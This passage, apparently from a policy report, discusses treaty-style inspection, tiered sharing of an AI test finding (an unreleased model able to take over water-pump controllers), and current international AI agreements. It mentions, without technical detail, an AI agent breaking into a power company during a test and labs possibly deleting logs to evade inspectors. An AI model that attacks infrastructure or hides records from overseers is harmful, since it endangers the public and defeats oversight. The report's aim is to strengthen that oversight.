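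The treaty's timetable would be too slow for AI. A country can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive before letting them into the site, so with the minimum notice it has five days to prepare. A chemical plant is hard to clean completely in that time, but a lab could delete its logs in minutes. The duty to preserve records should therefore begin before anyone requests an inspection. The lab could give an outside body a cryptographic hash of its logs every day, which would keep the contents private but expose later changes.

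The treaty's results are mixed. Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits, and by July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that members had declared, but Syria had not declared everything. In the treaty's first 25 years no government requested a challenge inspection, even though members accused one another of serious violations. A government that requests one risks retaliation, may have to reveal its sources and could be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing.

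An AI agreement should therefore make most visits routine, so that asking for one doesn't amount to an accusation. It would also have to deal with the national security exception that the United States would probably want for its labs. The law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the Convention already has one, which lets the president refuse a request to inspect a site if the inspection may threaten national security.

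### Sharing one finding in three tiers

Governments could share the finding about the pump controllers in tiers, because most of those that need to protect their water supply don't need to see how the attack works.

| Who receives it | What they receive | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Every member government | The make of controller, the seriousness of the threat, the testers' confidence, immediate precautions and the time of the next notice | Tell water companies to cut remote connections and watch for intruders |
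| Cleared experts from member governments | The model's name, the number of successful runs, the cost of each, and which safeguards were off | Judge how urgent the threat is and test other models for the same ability |
| A small team of inspectors | Full transcripts, the attack code and supervised use of the model | Confirm the finding and help the manufacturer fix the weakness |

The alert could be two sentences long. It might say that an AI model not yet on sale can take control of this make of controller, and that operators should disconnect these controllers from the internet until the manufacturer issues a fix. The manufacturer should get the alert first, even if only by a few hours, because every water company will call the manufacturer.

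A simple calculation shows how the tiers reduce the risk of leaks. If each government independently has a 2% chance of leaking a finding it receives, an alert sent to 50 governments has about a 64% chance of leaking. Test results shared with the 20 governments in the expert group have about a 33% chance, and attack code shared only with the five governments supplying inspectors has about a 10% chance. If all 50 governments received the code, its chance of leaking would rise to about 64%.

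Officials should therefore write the alert assuming that attackers will read it. Naming the controller shows attackers where to look, but a water company can't use an alert that leaves the name out. If the precaution is quick, as unplugging a remote connection usually is, naming the controller is probably worth the risk. If operators can't protect themselves until a fix exists, the case for waiting is stronger.

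The tiers do less against espionage. A member's own intelligence service may want the attack code, and a spy in the smallest group would have access to it. The inspectors should use the code in a secure room and leave without a copy. The host government's agencies may also want to keep the weakness secret so that they can use it against other countries. The chemical treaty's voting rule could help. An alert would go out after 12 hours unless a large majority of members voted to hold it back, so no single government could stop it once it had reached the group. But a host government could still withhold the finding from the group.

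Trade secrets are easier to protect, since an alert that a model can attack a pump reveals little about how the lab trained it. An alert to a water company can also leave out the lab's name. The experts do need the name, and since news about a dangerous model could move a lab's share price, the rules should bar them from trading on what they learn. EU officials would also need a confidentiality arrangement with a foreign regulator before giving it a lab's protected information.

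Export law mainly affects the inspectors. American rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. The rules generally don't apply to published information, so a public alert should cause few problems. Sharing test results may need a legal opinion, and sharing attack code could need a licence. The members should obtain licences for named inspectors in advance, because an application made during an emergency might not be approved before the emergency ends. The US government could still withdraw the licences, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June.

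States outside the expert group could fairly complain that those inside it were asking them to shut down equipment on trust, since they would bear the disruption but could not check whether the danger justified it. They might also suspect that richer members had protected their own networks first. Sending the alert to all members at the same time would reduce that suspicion. The states outside the group could also choose some of the cleared experts together, so that an engineer from Ghana, for example, could see the results on behalf of several African governments. The group could promise to answer members' questions within a set time and to publish a fuller account once the manufacturer had fixed the weakness.

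Even with these measures, a member government with no testers of its own would have to rely on someone else's judgement, but it would have more than one expert to ask and would get the warning in time to act on it.

### What governments have agreed so far

No arrangement like this existed in early December 2026. The existing ones impose much weaker duties on governments and labs, or none.

| Arrangement | Status | What it requires anyone to tell an outside government |
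|---|---|---|
| International network of AI institutes | Voluntary cooperation | Nothing; members exchange methods of testing |
| US–China incident channel | Political agreement between two governments | Nothing, unless the outside government is China |
| Call by 22 countries for safety measures | Proposal | Nothing |
| Dumfries House Principles | Voluntary principles | Nothing specific |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal | Nothing |
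| EU AI Act and US state laws | Binding duties on labs | Reports go to EU or state officials; other governments can read what labs must publish |

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, discussed how to test AI agents, and completed their first guidance on good practice.

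Governments will need to do this work before they can share secrets. If Britain and Japan measured success differently, their experts could read the same result from a lab and reach opposite conclusions. Members could also use the network to send alerts, since their technical staff already know one another.

Australia joined a call by 22 countries for international AI safety measures in September, two days before it told the public about the Medicare break-in. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Австралия присоединилась к призыву 22 стран ввести международные меры безопасности для ИИ*, reports that the countries want mandatory checks before launch, independent evaluation and the exchange of information about serious incidents. They did not agree on common rules or penalties.

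### The US–China channel

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

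US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China should be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash.

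If an American lab's agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Chinese officials would have to decide within hours whether the United States had attacked them. A call from American officials might help, but only if the lab had told them about the break-in and the Chinese officials believed them. Governments can't share a lab's report before they receive it, and in the Medicare case OpenAI's report took weeks.

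The dialogue is also part of the two countries' trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held the first session during the eighth round of those talks. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it and that the next session would be on 27 November. Neither government seems to have published an account of the November session by early December.

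A quarrel over tariffs or chips could therefore interrupt talks about safety. That didn't happen in November, when the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips on the 16th and Trump still met Xi in Shenzhen three days later. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. Other governments should treat the agreement as Bessent's account of a conversation until either country publishes a text.

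The US is willing to talk to China but does not want new international institutions. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the US set out to persuade the G20, a group of major economies, not to create new institutions for AI. Canada argued for a balance between innovation and public safety. At the Shenzhen summit Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said the technology needed watching.

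China is more open to international bodies, at least in public. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither statement commits China to letting foreign inspectors into a Chinese lab, and its long resistance to American audit inspectors suggests it would want something substantial in return for access.

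### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026, King Charles III launched ten principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. The principles are named after the Scottish house where he had gathered technology leaders in September. According to The National, executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch.

ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that the principles call for AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and for humans to remain in control. They also state that developers and organisations that deploy AI should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that helped run the discussions and published the text, says the principles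 are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation.

If a lab hid an incident, a government could quote the principle on honesty to it, which might embarrass the lab but would carry no penalty. The passages that news agencies quoted set no deadline for reporting and name no authority to receive a report. The private conversations at such meetings may help Britain more than the text does, since the AI minister credited the September gathering with helping AISI regain access to American models.

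### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain hopes its G20 presidency in 2027 will produce more than principles. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Under the guardrails, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and is kept from people who would misuse it.

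Burnham wants leaders to sign the compact at their summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. Before then, the UN General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December 2026, and a global dialogue on AI governance will follow in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

AISI was due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but had apparently not done so by 5 December. Once the draft appears, officials should check whether it covers models a lab never sells, who receives incident reports and how soon, and whether a host government can stop a lab from sending them. A draft that did not settle these points would add little to what labs already promise.

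The British government also plans to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A shared rule would be harder for labs to avoid than a British one. But without its own law, Britain will have little to show other countries as an example, and if the talks fail, it will have lost a year.

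*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. People familiar with the British plans described a looser compact to Politico, as reported in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. One called it almost a "coalition of the willing", and another said success would be a huge victory for middle powers. Politico reported that few people knew what form the compact would take, and that Britain would probably avoid any substantial move in Miami and begin private talks instead.

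Krasodomski is right about an agreement to control how labs develop their models, because the leading labs are in those two countries. A warning system needs less, because AISI could send alerts about its own test results to the other members of the network. Burnham has already offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The other members could send alerts about their own tests of open-weight models. To warn other governments about results on unreleased models, AISI would need the labs' permission, which it should request when it next renews its agreements with them.
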